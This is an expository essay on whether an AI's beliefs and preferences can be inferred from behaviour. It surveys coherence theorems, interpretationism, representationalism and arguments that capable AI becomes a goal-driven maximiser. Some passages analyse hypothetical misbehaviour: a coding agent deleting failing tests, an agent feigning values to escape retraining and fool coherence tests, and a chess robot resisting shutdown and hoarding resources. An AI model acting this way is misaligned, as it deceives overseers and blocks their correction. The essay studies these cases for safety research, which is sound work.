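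The proof assumes a programming language in which such steps are short, since one could always design a language in which the true explanation took a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much more complex than the empty ones, because it would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

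Nobody really believes that the watering robot hates plants and is bad at killing them. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how sensibly they pursue it, which they can't have learned from observation alone. Those assumptions matter in more ordinary cases, such as when a coding agent keeps deleting tests that its program fails. The agent might want a test report with no failures and be pursuing that efficiently, or it might want a working program and mistakenly believe that the tests are out of date. If it stops after its supervisor explains why the tests matter, the supervisor may have corrected a mistake or may only have taught the agent that somebody is checking.

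### What counts as the same option

Applying an axiom such as transitivity means comparing choices, so somebody has to decide when two choices involve the same options. Amartya Sen made this point in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) with the example of a dinner guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two, but takes nothing when the bowl holds only one. These choices look inconsistent, because removing an apple the guest didn't choose has changed the choice between the other apple and nothing. The inconsistency disappears once we know that the guest considers it rude to take the last apple. Sen concluded that choices can be consistent or inconsistent only in relation to the aims, values or norms behind them.

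In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome describes a man named Maurice who chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and mountaineering over staying at home because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular. But Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, so there are four options and no circle. If he may always split options this way, nothing he does could violate transitivity, and any behaviour maximises some utility function.

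Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if it would be reasonable to prefer one to the other. This gives transitivity some content again, but it requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, and coherence requirements were meant to make such judgements about an unfamiliar mind unnecessary. Sometimes the judgement is easy. If a language model always picks whichever option comes first in the question, few people would count "first-listed apple" and "second-listed apple" as different outcomes. It is harder to say whether a model that gives blunt criticism in private but not in front of the user's colleagues has changed its ranking or faced a different option.

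### Coherent answers on someone else's behalf

When a researcher asks a model whether it would rather save ten lives or receive a million dollars, the model chooses between two pieces of text, and the only consequences are whatever people do after reading its answer. Its answers could therefore follow one utility function over the outcomes described in the questions while the model has quite different preferences about the consequences of answering.

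This need not involve deception. Andrews advises researchers to give a model a fixed role, such as forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree. If a model answers as a cautious retiree and passes every test, the researcher has obtained a utility function for the retiree. Even when nobody assigns a role, the model may not be speaking for itself, because it may have learned in training to answer as a certain kind of assistant would.

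An agent could also do this on purpose. Suppose it wants above all to keep running, and expects its developers to retrain it if they find out. It answers thousands of questions exactly as an agent devoted to its users' privacy would. These answers fit a utility function it doesn't have, but giving them is the best way to maximise its real one. More questions of the same kind wouldn't expose it unless it made a mistake. A higher score on a coherence test might not even be evidence of sincerity, because a skilful pretender has a single clear character to imitate and could outscore an honest agent, whose preferences may be vague or conflicting.

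### What would narrow the answers down

The simplest way to measure an agent's attitudes is to add assumptions beyond coherence. To measure a credence in rain, a researcher can assume that the value of the payment doesn't depend on the weather, which is probably safe for small sums and ordinary events. Many methods in inverse reinforcement learning assume that an agent is noisily rational, meaning that it makes random errors but picks better actions more often than worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this assumption fails when errors are systematic. If someone puts off filing their taxes every year, a program that makes this assumption may infer that they like paying late fees. Lewis wanted to discard any interpretation that would be unreasonable for someone who had lived the agent's life. That would exclude the plant-hating robot, but it is harder to say what would be reasonable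 for a language model, given its history.

Researchers can also watch the agent in more varied conditions. Suppose the agent that is indifferent between the two dollar tickets hears a trusted forecaster put the chance of rain at 50 percent. If it had a credence of 1/2 and valued money equally in all weather, it will stay indifferent. If it had a credence of 1/3 and valued money twice as much in the rain, it will now prefer the rain ticket. But this test distinguishes the two cases only if the agent adopts 50 percent as its credence. An agent that valued money equally in all weather but took "50 percent" to mean two-thirds would also come to prefer the rain ticket, by the same margin.

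Some theorems address how much observing an agent in varied environments helps identify its reward function. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an observer can't identify an agent's reward function from its behaviour in a single fixed environment. If a robot always turns left in a maze, it may want to reach the charger on the left or avoid the noise on the right, and an experimenter who can't move either one can't tell which. The paper also proves that an experimenter who can freely change the effects of the agent's actions can recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible, in fairly few experiments. For agents that trade off reward against keeping their actions varied, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives conditions under which two different environments are enough to identify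 the reward function, apart from an added constant.

Some gaps remain however many environments there are. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that when an environment includes variables outside the agent's control, observing any number of experts may not be enough to identify the reward function. For example, an agent that can't affect the weather has no way to act on a liking for rain. More importantly, these positive results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies when the observer doesn't know this, even if the observer has seen everything the agent would ever do.

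*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the most encouraging recent result about beliefs. A world model here is a set of probabilities for what each action will lead to in each state of the environment. The paper proves that an observer can work out an accurate world model by watching a sufficiently competent agent pursue a wide range of goals, without assuming that the agent satisfies any axioms of rationality.

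The method resembles Ramsey's bets and the urn. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate with some unknown probability. A researcher tells the agent to pull it 100 times, and with its first move the agent must commit to one of two ways to succeed: the gate opens at most 60 times, or it opens more than 60 times. A competent agent commits to the likelier one, so the researcher can vary the threshold to find where the agent switches. If it switches at about 70, the gate opens about 70 percent of the time.

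Competence has an exact definition here. Let n be the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate, so that its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the true probability of some result is P, the error in the researcher's estimate of P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent that handles 101-step goals perfectly, this comes to about 0.07. It rises to 0.1 if the agent achieves goals of that length only half as often as possible, and falls to 0.007 if the agent handles 10,001-step goals perfectly. Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the formula suggests, even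 though every agent failed completely at some goals.

Unlike Savage's theorem, the result also shows that the agent has learned about its environment. Richens and colleagues note that one can fit beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random and knows nothing about its surroundings, but their agent couldn't have achieved so many goals without encoding how the environment works.

However, the recovered probabilities are those of the environment, and the agent's own beliefs could differ. To recover those beliefs, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent has a world model and does nearly as well as possible according to that model, instead of assuming that it is competent. This is much weaker than Savage's axioms, because it allows for mistakes and needs only the agent's top choice, but it still assumes that the agent has beliefs and acts on them. Richens and colleagues also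 prove that nothing can be recovered from agents that pursue only immediate results. Their proof covers only agents that can see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this restriction.

The result doesn't help with utilities, because the researcher chooses the goals and assumes that the agent pursues them. An agent that only pretended to pursue them would mislead the researcher about the lever as well. Predicting what an agent will do in a new environment is even harder. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a world model guides the agent and derives limits on how well anyone could use the agent's behaviour alone to predict what it will do in unfamiliar environments.

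Researchers can also examine the internal activity of an AI system, which they can't do with a human stranger. In the interpretability work that Richens and colleagues describe, researchers train a small program called a probe to read features of the world, such as the positions of pieces on a game board, from a network's internal activity. They then alter that activity and check whether the network acts as though the board had changed. In principle, this could distinguish Holmes after his injury from Holmes before it, or a pretender from an honest agent, even when their choices were identical. But because the probe is itself trained, Richens and colleagues warn that it may be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network or in the probe. The problem of the rain tickets also remains. Activity that rises whenever the agent is more willing to bet on rain might represent how likely the agent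 thinks rain is or how much a dollar would be worth to it in the rain. To tell which, the researcher needs an account of what makes an internal state a belief.

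## The view that beliefs and preferences are whatever best makes sense of behaviour

Interpretationists give an account of beliefs and preferences that starts with behaviour rather than internal states. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define the view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They point out that this standard doesn't require consciousness and that even very simple creatures could meet it.

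On this view, an agent's true beliefs and preferences are the ones that the best interpretation assigns to it, because there is no further fact about what it believes and wants. But many combinations of credences and utilities fit a coherent agent's choices, and some are absurd. Interpretationists therefore judge an interpretation by more than its fit with the agent's choices.

### What makes an interpretation good

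Donald Davidson imagined interpreting a speaker of an unknown language from scratch. What the speaker says depends on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes, so the interpreter can't work out either one alone. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was to assume that the speaker is mostly right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and to use that assumption to decipher the words. He looked for a theory on which the speaker is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards. Coherence is a precondition, since Davidson thought that "beliefs" that didn't fit with one another wouldn't be beliefs at all. But the assumption that the beliefs are mostly true is what connects them to the world, because a speaker could have consistent beliefs about a rainstorm that isn't happening.

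In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis starts with every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would behave in other circumstances, and asks what Karl believes, desires and means. He proposes six principles, most of which concern Karl's language. The two that matter most for beliefs and desires are rationalisation and Lewis's own version of charity.

Rationalisation requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each thing he does has the highest expected utility of the acts open to him. Coherence is a precondition, because we can compare the expected utilities of his options only if his attitudes are coherent enough.

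Charity requires that some shared way of learning from evidence would lead both us and Karl to the beliefs we each hold, given the evidence we each have. Likewise, some shared set of basic values would lead both us and Karl to the desires we each have, given our beliefs. So Karl may be wrong about something if his evidence was misleading. The match need only be approximate, since his upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel.

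Charity can narrow down interpretations that coherence leaves open. An agent that is indifferent between a ticket that pays if it rains and one that pays the same amount if it doesn't might have a credence of 1/2 in rain. It might instead have a credence of 1/3 and value money twice as much when it rains. If all it knows about the weather is a reliable forecast of a 50 percent chance of rain, and it never takes taxis and so doesn't need extra money for them in the rain, Lewis's principle of charity favours 1/2.

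Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, stresses that Lewis required only "near-enough" rationality, which leaves room for error. Elliott also calls it a myth that Lewis was an interpretationist in the usual sense. Lewis thought that beliefs and desires are inner states with certain causal roles, and that we label those states with contents much as we label temperatures with numbers.

Daniel Dennett's version relies most on prediction. Someone playing against a chess program can't trace its calculations, but can suppose that it wants to win, work out what it ought to believe about the position, and predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. On his view, if an observer can reliably predict what a system will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it, the system has those beliefs and desires. The observer attributes what the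 system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, which favours true beliefs and reasonable desires. The observer also assumes that the system is rational, which includes being coherent, and this assumption is justified as long as the predictions succeed.

### Whether ChatGPT has a mind

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models meet standards like these. They find strong evidence that the models represent the world internally, but consider it an open question whether the models' behaviour is organised enough for them to have beliefs and desires. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, since to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this view, a model whose outputs served no stable goals would have neither.

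That a chatbot can only write doesn't matter much, because a person whose whole life consisted of sending and receiving text could still have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. After playing the proposer, ChatGPT-4 tended to ask for a smaller share when it later played the responder.

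Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a job into parts, write a plan, run tests and try something else when a test fails. We naturally explain this by what an agent wants to build and what it thinks is in the files. But the goals come from the user's instructions, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that the agents they discuss start each session without memories of the last. They also raise the possibility that an agent's apparent goals are a patchwork left by different stages of training and different instructions.

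Instability may be the most serious problem for this view, because a small change in wording can change a model's behaviour a lot. One reply is that every conversation creates a new agent, so the one playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another wrote yesterday. Another reply is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied answers, some of which are lies. This second reply needs independent support. If "pleasing the user" covers whatever the model writes, it explains no more than the claim that a plant-watering robot waters plants out of habit.

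### Predicting words and choosing acts

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the way language models produce text prevents them from fully satisfying the axioms. A model picks its words by their probability, so when asked how likely an event is, it estimates which answer is likely to come next rather than how likely the event is.

Suppose a model is torn between three forecasts for a tennis tournament that only one player can win. The numbers are Goldstein's:

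| Forecast | Model's weight on it | Ana wins | Bea wins | Ana or Bea wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each forecast is coherent. But suppose a user asks about each result in a separate conversation, and the model always gives its most probable answer. Its answers are 30 percent for Ana and 40 percent for Bea, as in the first forecast. For "Ana or Bea" it gives 30 percent, because the other two forecasts share that figure and their combined weight is 0.6. If winning tickets pay $100, the model will buy one on Ana for $30 and one on Bea for $40, and sell one on "Ana or Bea" for $30. It loses $40 whoever wins. A person with the same doubts would take a weighted average of the forecasts and get 21, 25 and 46 percent, which add up correctly.

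The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose the model puts a weight of 0.4 on the ranking A, B, C, and 0.2 on each of the rankings B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. It then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a weight of 0.6. Majority voting in a committee can produce the same cycle, even if every member has a consistent ranking. Experiments would have to show whether current models contain several rankings. If they pick their answers at random in proportion to the weights, as chatbots usually do, any weight on a second ranking is enough to produce an occasional cycle.

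Goldstein traces the problem to a difference between probability and expected value. In a raffle with one prize, the chance of winning "a car or a bicycle" is the sum of the chances of winning each, but the value of winning "a car or a bicycle" lies between the values of the two. Choosing the most likely description of an act is therefore quite different from choosing the best act.

The "never" in the title depends on some assumptions, which Goldstein examines. One is that the model's word probabilities respect the meanings of sentences, so that its answers about "Ana or Bea" reflect the same forecasts as its answers about Ana. Another is that the model stays uncertain about which probability or preference to state. If it averaged the forecasts internally and then put nearly all its weight on "21 percent", the problem would almost disappear. Goldstein replies that training on varied human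 text discourages such confidence. That is plausible for a model trained only to predict text, but developers also train chatbots to give particular kinds of answers, and a model that chooses words by probability can still give one answer nearly all the weight. The argument also assumes that the answers come from separate conversations. Within a single conversation, the model's earlier answers of 30 and 40 percent are part of its input, so it can answer 70.

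For interpretationists, the result matters only if it makes models too incoherent to interpret. Goldstein grants that perfect coherence is too much to ask, since people's preferences may also be intransitive. But he thinks language models differ from people in kind. We can describe a person as maximising expected utility apart from some noise or a few specific biases, whereas he argues that a language model's behaviour is better explained by saying that it follows its word probabilities.

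A model's word probabilities don't seem to make beliefs and preferences unnecessary for predicting what it does. Neurons explain what people do, but we still need beliefs and desires to predict it. A user who knows that a model follows its word probabilities still doesn't know which words are probable. If supposing that a coding agent wants the program to run lets the user predict that it will look for a missing file, the supposition is useful in the way Dennett had in mind. How often such predictions succeed matters more than whether the model could ever be perfectly coherent.

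### Beliefs as internal representations

Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in how the system works. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that with language models we should look for such states directly. We can't pay a model for good forecasts or be sure that it would care about the money, but we can read and alter everything inside it. They propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

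- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic or the rules of probability, covers combinations of sentences such as "A and B", and stays the same when a sentence is reworded. (This is broader than obeying the axioms.)
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
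- Use: the model relies on it in deciding what to write.

The accuracy requirement resembles Davidson's principle of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, which would be closer to Lewis's view, but truth is easier to check. However, researchers can check truth only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with it. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined a probe that seemed to detect whether a model believed simple statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France". On a set of common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent when they added statements containing "not".

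A researcher can test coherence on unsettled questions as well, but some properties other than belief are coherent too. Suppose a probe picks out the sentences that are true in some fictional world. They will be consistent with one another, but the model need not believe any of them. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore conclude that coherence alone can't identify beliefs and that the other conditions are needed.

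The clearest difference between a belief and information that is merely present in a model is that the model uses the belief. In Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, a probe could read the state of each square with an error rate of 1.7 percent. That alone doesn't show that the model uses the information, so researchers who probe a game-playing network for the state of the board also alter what they find, to test whether the network uses it.

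Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that even all four conditions are enough. A defence lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that the client is innocent, and reason consistently from that, without believing it. A model could do the same, and a probe might not distinguish acceptance from belief. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the context, the evidence and the stakes and observe how the model behaved.

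### Ties, roles and lookup tables

If two equally good interpretations of a model predict different behaviour in an untried situation, the tie may only reflect our ignorance, because on Lewis's view an interpretation must fit the agent's dispositions as well as its past behaviour. But the two might remain tied however much we learned. Lewis (1983) holds, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, that the agent's attitudes are then indeterminate wherever the interpretations conflict. We can credit it with only the attitudes they share or, more boldly, with all the attitudes in both. If nothing about the agent with the rain tickets favoured 1/2 over 1/3, it would have no exact credence in rain for a researcher to report.

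Lewis was not surprised that conflicting interpretations can tie when none fits well, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. He refused to believe that two conflicting interpretations could both fit perfectly, and said that a proof of this would show that we had missed a principle. He offered no argument for this and called it a credo. For language models, though, imperfect fits are the more likely problem.

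In the postscripts, Lewis also makes a person's beliefs depend on more than his own behaviour. If one calculator of a mass-produced model is defective, we still read its memory by the scheme that works for the others. In the same way, Lewis says, Karl's beliefs are those that the best scheme for his kind assigns to his inner states. This would let Lewis say that Sherlock Holmes, after the blow to the head, really has Moriarty's beliefs, even though his choices haven't changed. A language model's kind is harder to identify. It could be all copies of that model or every model with the same design, and Lewis accepts that an unclear choice of kind creates further indeterminacy.

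If a model is coherent only while it plays a cautious retiree, interpretationists can say either that the conversation has created an agent that wants to protect its savings, or that one agent underlies every conversation and wants to play whatever part it is given. The better interpretation is the one that explains more of the behaviour. When an actor playing Hamlet leaves the stage because a fire alarm rings, we conclude that he doesn't believe he is Hamlet. Researchers could look for similar breaks in the model's performance as the retiree. If it drops the role whenever a user seems to be in danger, for example, it has a concern that belongs to no single role. If they never find a consistent concern of this kind, interpretationists should conclude that the model has preferences only within each role. The retiree's score on a coherence test can't decide between these possibilities.

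The lookup table is the hardest case for this view. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up everything said so far in an enormous table and printing the sensible reply stored beside it. Its behaviour could be as coherent as any person's. An interpretationist who considers only behaviour has to say that it has beliefs and desires, which most people find very hard to accept. One can reply that no such machine could exist, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10<sup>470</sup> strings of just 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. But this avoids the question of whether the machine would have beliefs and desires if it did exist.

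Lewis can ask whether anything in the machine plays the causal role of beliefs and desires. His answer still isn't obvious, because, as Elliott explains, he often treated a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as one state, and the machine's current place in the table might count as such a state. Lewis might have left the case undecided, since he saw little reason for our everyday understanding of the mind to settle puzzles that never come up.

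The puzzle would arise if language models only retrieved memorised answers, but Goldstein and Levinstein give evidence that they do more. Researchers trained a model on Othello games but left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the model played those games as well as the others. Another network, trained to do a form of addition, at first got every training example right but did badly on new ones. After thousands more rounds of training it had learned a general method, and further training then removed the memorised answers.

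## The view that capable AI must become coherent

Coherence might help to predict the behaviour of AI systems that don't exist yet, even though there is no behaviour to interpret. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of almost any design would come to act like expected-utility maximisers, and that this could make a system dangerous even if its goal was harmless.

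In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. If it preferred Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it would waste time and energy driving in circles. Omohundro thinks markets and natural selection make agents more rational because competitors exploit such weaknesses. But competitors can only exploit the weaknesses they have found. An AI that could examine and rewrite its own program would have a reason to look for all the others too, and to remove any that didn't take too many resources to fix.

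His example of a harmless goal is winning at chess. A robot that maximised its expected number of wins would try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it couldn't win games while unplugged. It would protect its utility function from changes, because a future version of itself with a different goal would win less often. It would also try to acquire computers and energy, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources.

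Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* expands on the reasoning about waste using the idea of a dominated strategy, which is worse than some available alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and better in none. Suppose Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. Because she bought oranges for 4 apples each and sold them for less, she ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than if she had not traded.

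Yudkowsky makes the same point about gambles with a version of Allais's example. Someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. The second pair offers the same options as the first, but only if the person wins a coin toss. A switch selects which option the person gets after winning the toss, and it starts on the certain million. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If they win the toss, they pay another penny to move it back. Leaving the switch alone would have led to the same outcome and saved them one penny if they lost the toss, or two if they won.

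Yudkowsky doesn't expect advanced AI to be perfectly coherent, because perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an earlier article, he made the more modest claim that strong enough optimisation would remove any violation simple enough for people to predict. If we could see that an AI was about to pay to go in a circle, the AI could presumably see it too. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

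1. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, and so waste something it values.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems won't waste what they value, at least not in ways that people could notice.
3. So these systems will look to us like expected-utility maximisers, whatever they want.
4. Expected-utility maximisers tend to protect themselves, gather resources and resist changes to their goals.
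5. So sufficiently capable AI systems will tend to do these things, unless somebody designs them not to.

### Agents that can't compare their options

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem supports the claim about dominated strategies. He defined a coherence theorem as one that says an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. He checked the theorems that writers on AI had cited and concluded that there are no coherence theorems.

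The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect expected utility to a list of axioms that includes completeness, but they aren't about dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's credences, so an agent could meet their conditions and still be unable to rank its options. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had recommended as the real argument for expected utility, comes closest to connecting expected utility with dominated strategies. It shows that a policy for responding to observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that rules out no possibility. But the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

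The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought this omission was harmless, since the theorem holds for agents of that kind. Thornley replied that completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish.

A forced choice doesn't distinguish between two ways of lacking a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. But if someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to one of them probably won't settle the matter. Thornley calls this second kind of lack a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

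Let A be the egg plus a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A. Someone offers to swap A for B, and then B for A-minus. The agent could accept both offers without acting against its preferences, and it would have given away a dollar for nothing.

But the agent doesn't have to accept both. Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A, it refuses A-minus and keeps the album. It didn't prefer A-minus to the album, so by its own standards it loses nothing by refusing.

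Following this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences. Suppose it has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule would force it to take the worse option only if B were worse than A and C were worse than B. But then both B and C would be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A. This proof assumes that the agent knows which offers are coming and that its strict preferences are transitive, so it doesn't apply to the driver circling between Memphis and Chicago.

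Sami Petersen proved more general results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). In his version of the rule, the agent considers the plans still acceptable to it and drops any that were worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. An agent that follows this rule and reasons backwards from the end never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even if chance affects what it will receive. Petersen requires only that no cycle of preferences include a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

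These results matter for safety because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that let people switch them off. If an agent has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, even when one of them comes with a small bonus, it has no reason to give anything up to influence when the shutdown happens.

### Whether the gaps would last

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that if an agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction completed a money pump, since the agent would have no reason to object. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule does have a reason to object.

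John Wentworth and David Lorell offer a better reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Four years earlier, Wentworth had written that there was nothing wrong with an agent that wouldn't trade an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. He now thinks such an agent follows a dominated strategy. We can picture the agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. The members could all gain by agreeing in advance to give way to one another on different trades.

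For example, suppose one member of the committee cares only about money and the other only about free time. A coin toss will decide which of two offers the agent gets. It will either be able to buy 5 hours of free time for $10, or be able to sell 1 hour for $50. These are the possible plans:

| Plan | Average change in money | Average change in free time | Value of an hour that would justify the plan |
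|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse either offer | $0 | 0 hours | None |
| Buy but don't sell | −$5 | +2.5 hours | More than $50 |
| Sell but don't buy | +$25 | −0.5 hours | Less than $2 |
| Accept either offer | +$20 | +2 hours | Between $2 and $50 |

If the members waited for the toss and then used their vetoes, the agent would refuse whichever offer came up. Yet both members would do better on average if it accepted whichever came up. The agent may have no preference among the three plans other than refusing both offers, but each is what an agent with some fixed price for an hour would choose. So by avoiding waste, it comes to act as though it had such a price, even though its preferences don't determine what the price should be.

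Petersen replies that following a plan doesn't fill a gap in one's preferences. A mule that can't compare hay with water may pick the hay arbitrarily and walk towards it. We can then predict where it will go, but it would have been equally happy to pick the water. If agents later meet options they hadn't imagined when planning, their earlier choices can lead them to act as if they had filled some gaps, but Petersen proves that some options will always remain unranked.

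One reader objected that the agent still fills the gaps, only earlier, when it chooses its plan. That seems right about behaviour, since an agent that planned for a wide enough range of possible trades would act much like an expected-utility maximiser from then on. The danger for Thornley's proposal is that an agent might decide in advance how much it would give up to stay switched on, just as the committee settles on a price for an hour. But an outsider couldn't have deduced that amount from the demand for coherence, and an agent that can't foresee most of its choices has less opportunity to decide on one.

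Thornley concedes that ordinary training might produce expected-utility maximisers for reasons unrelated to these theorems, and that an AI with incomplete preferences could still be dangerous.

### The cost of avoiding exploitation

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also denies that every violation of the axioms leads to a sure loss, but his doubts concern continuity. He suspects that a money-pump argument for completeness does succeed when the aim is only to predict what an AI will do.

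An agent might be willing to pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some disaster, and also a penny to avoid a risk of 1 percent, one in a billion, or any smaller number. This agent violates continuity. Its choices may seem strange, but it never suffers a sure loss, because each penny buys something it wants. If a swindler offered to prevent an infinite disaster for £100, the agent would still have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether spending the £100 another way would do more to prevent infinite disasters.

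Bales objects more broadly to the premise that capable systems won't waste what they value. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. A democracy may reverse its policies when a new party takes power, and so spend resources both adopting a policy and abandoning it. If these weaknesses were very damaging, one would expect competition to have removed them.

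Violations of the coherence axioms may do an AI little harm, because a weakness does no harm until somebody exploits it or events happen to trigger it. To exploit an AI's circular preferences about a rare mineral, someone would have to know about them and have access to the mineral. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect an AI against lies, threats or a trader who knows more about the stock market. A developer with limited resources might make an AI harder to exploit by teaching it finance.

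Coherence has other drawbacks. Finding the option with the highest expected utility becomes computationally intractable when an agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world. An AI might also have reasons not to build a coherent successor. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and could train a successor that prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. The successor would pay to swap C for A. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying for a worse option.

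Bales concludes that complete immunity to exploitation probably isn't worth what it takes to achieve, but he expects optimisation to push AI systems in that direction, especially in situations they often meet or people are likely to exploit. This is close to what Yudkowsky needs, since he claims only that people won't be able to spot violations of coherence. But the example of company boards also counts against that weaker claim. Everyone can see that majority voting can produce circular preferences, and boards keep using it because it is useful in other ways.

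Yudkowsky allowed that a system could become powerful without much of the optimisation that removes incoherence, for instance if its builders ran a fixed set of algorithms on an enormous amount of hardware. He estimated a 75 percent chance that any AI powerful enough to affect humanity's survival would have undergone strong, general optimisation.

### Coherence without goals

Shah (2018) argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that every possible agent looks like an expected-utility maximiser, so even if advanced AI will look like one, we learn nothing from that.

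Any policy that specifies an action for every possible history of the world so far maximises some utility function. One such function gives the agent 1 point whenever it does what the policy specifies and 0 points otherwise. An agent with that policy earns a point at every step, and any other agent earns less.

This is true of a robot that only twitches, and of an agent that always picks the action whose name comes first alphabetically. Neither is goal-directed in any ordinary sense, and nobody can money-pump them. We already know from Broome's reluctant mountaineer that one can make any choices consistent by describing the options finely enough, and Shah's construction does this for an agent's whole life.

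Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent. It could contain an excellent model of the world, including how to bring about whatever outcomes it preferred, without using that model to choose its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot. But then the reason to expect goal-directed AI comes from what people build rather than from the axioms.

The point also affects the common worry that a small error in an AI's utility function could lead to catastrophe. A utility function could assign 1 to some complete histories of the world and 0 to the rest. If it wrongly assigns 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe, the likely result is a stubbed toe. The worry makes sense when the error is in a goal, such as an error about whether people's experiences should reflect reality, but Shah's agents needn't have goals. Omohundro defined an intelligent system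 as one that tries to accomplish some goal, so his conclusions about self-protection and resources depend on that definition as much as on coherence.

Richard Ngo examined the same problem in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment among mutually exclusive outcomes. To apply them to behaviour over time, we have to decide what an outcome is. Ngo considers defining it as either the state of the world at an instant (a "world-state") or the entire course of events from beginning to end (a "world-trajectory").

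Suppose an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are world-trajectories, this is not incoherent, because the agent may value a round trip. Defining outcomes this way means that no behaviour could be incoherent. If outcomes are world-states, the agent seems to have paid $150 to get back to where it started.

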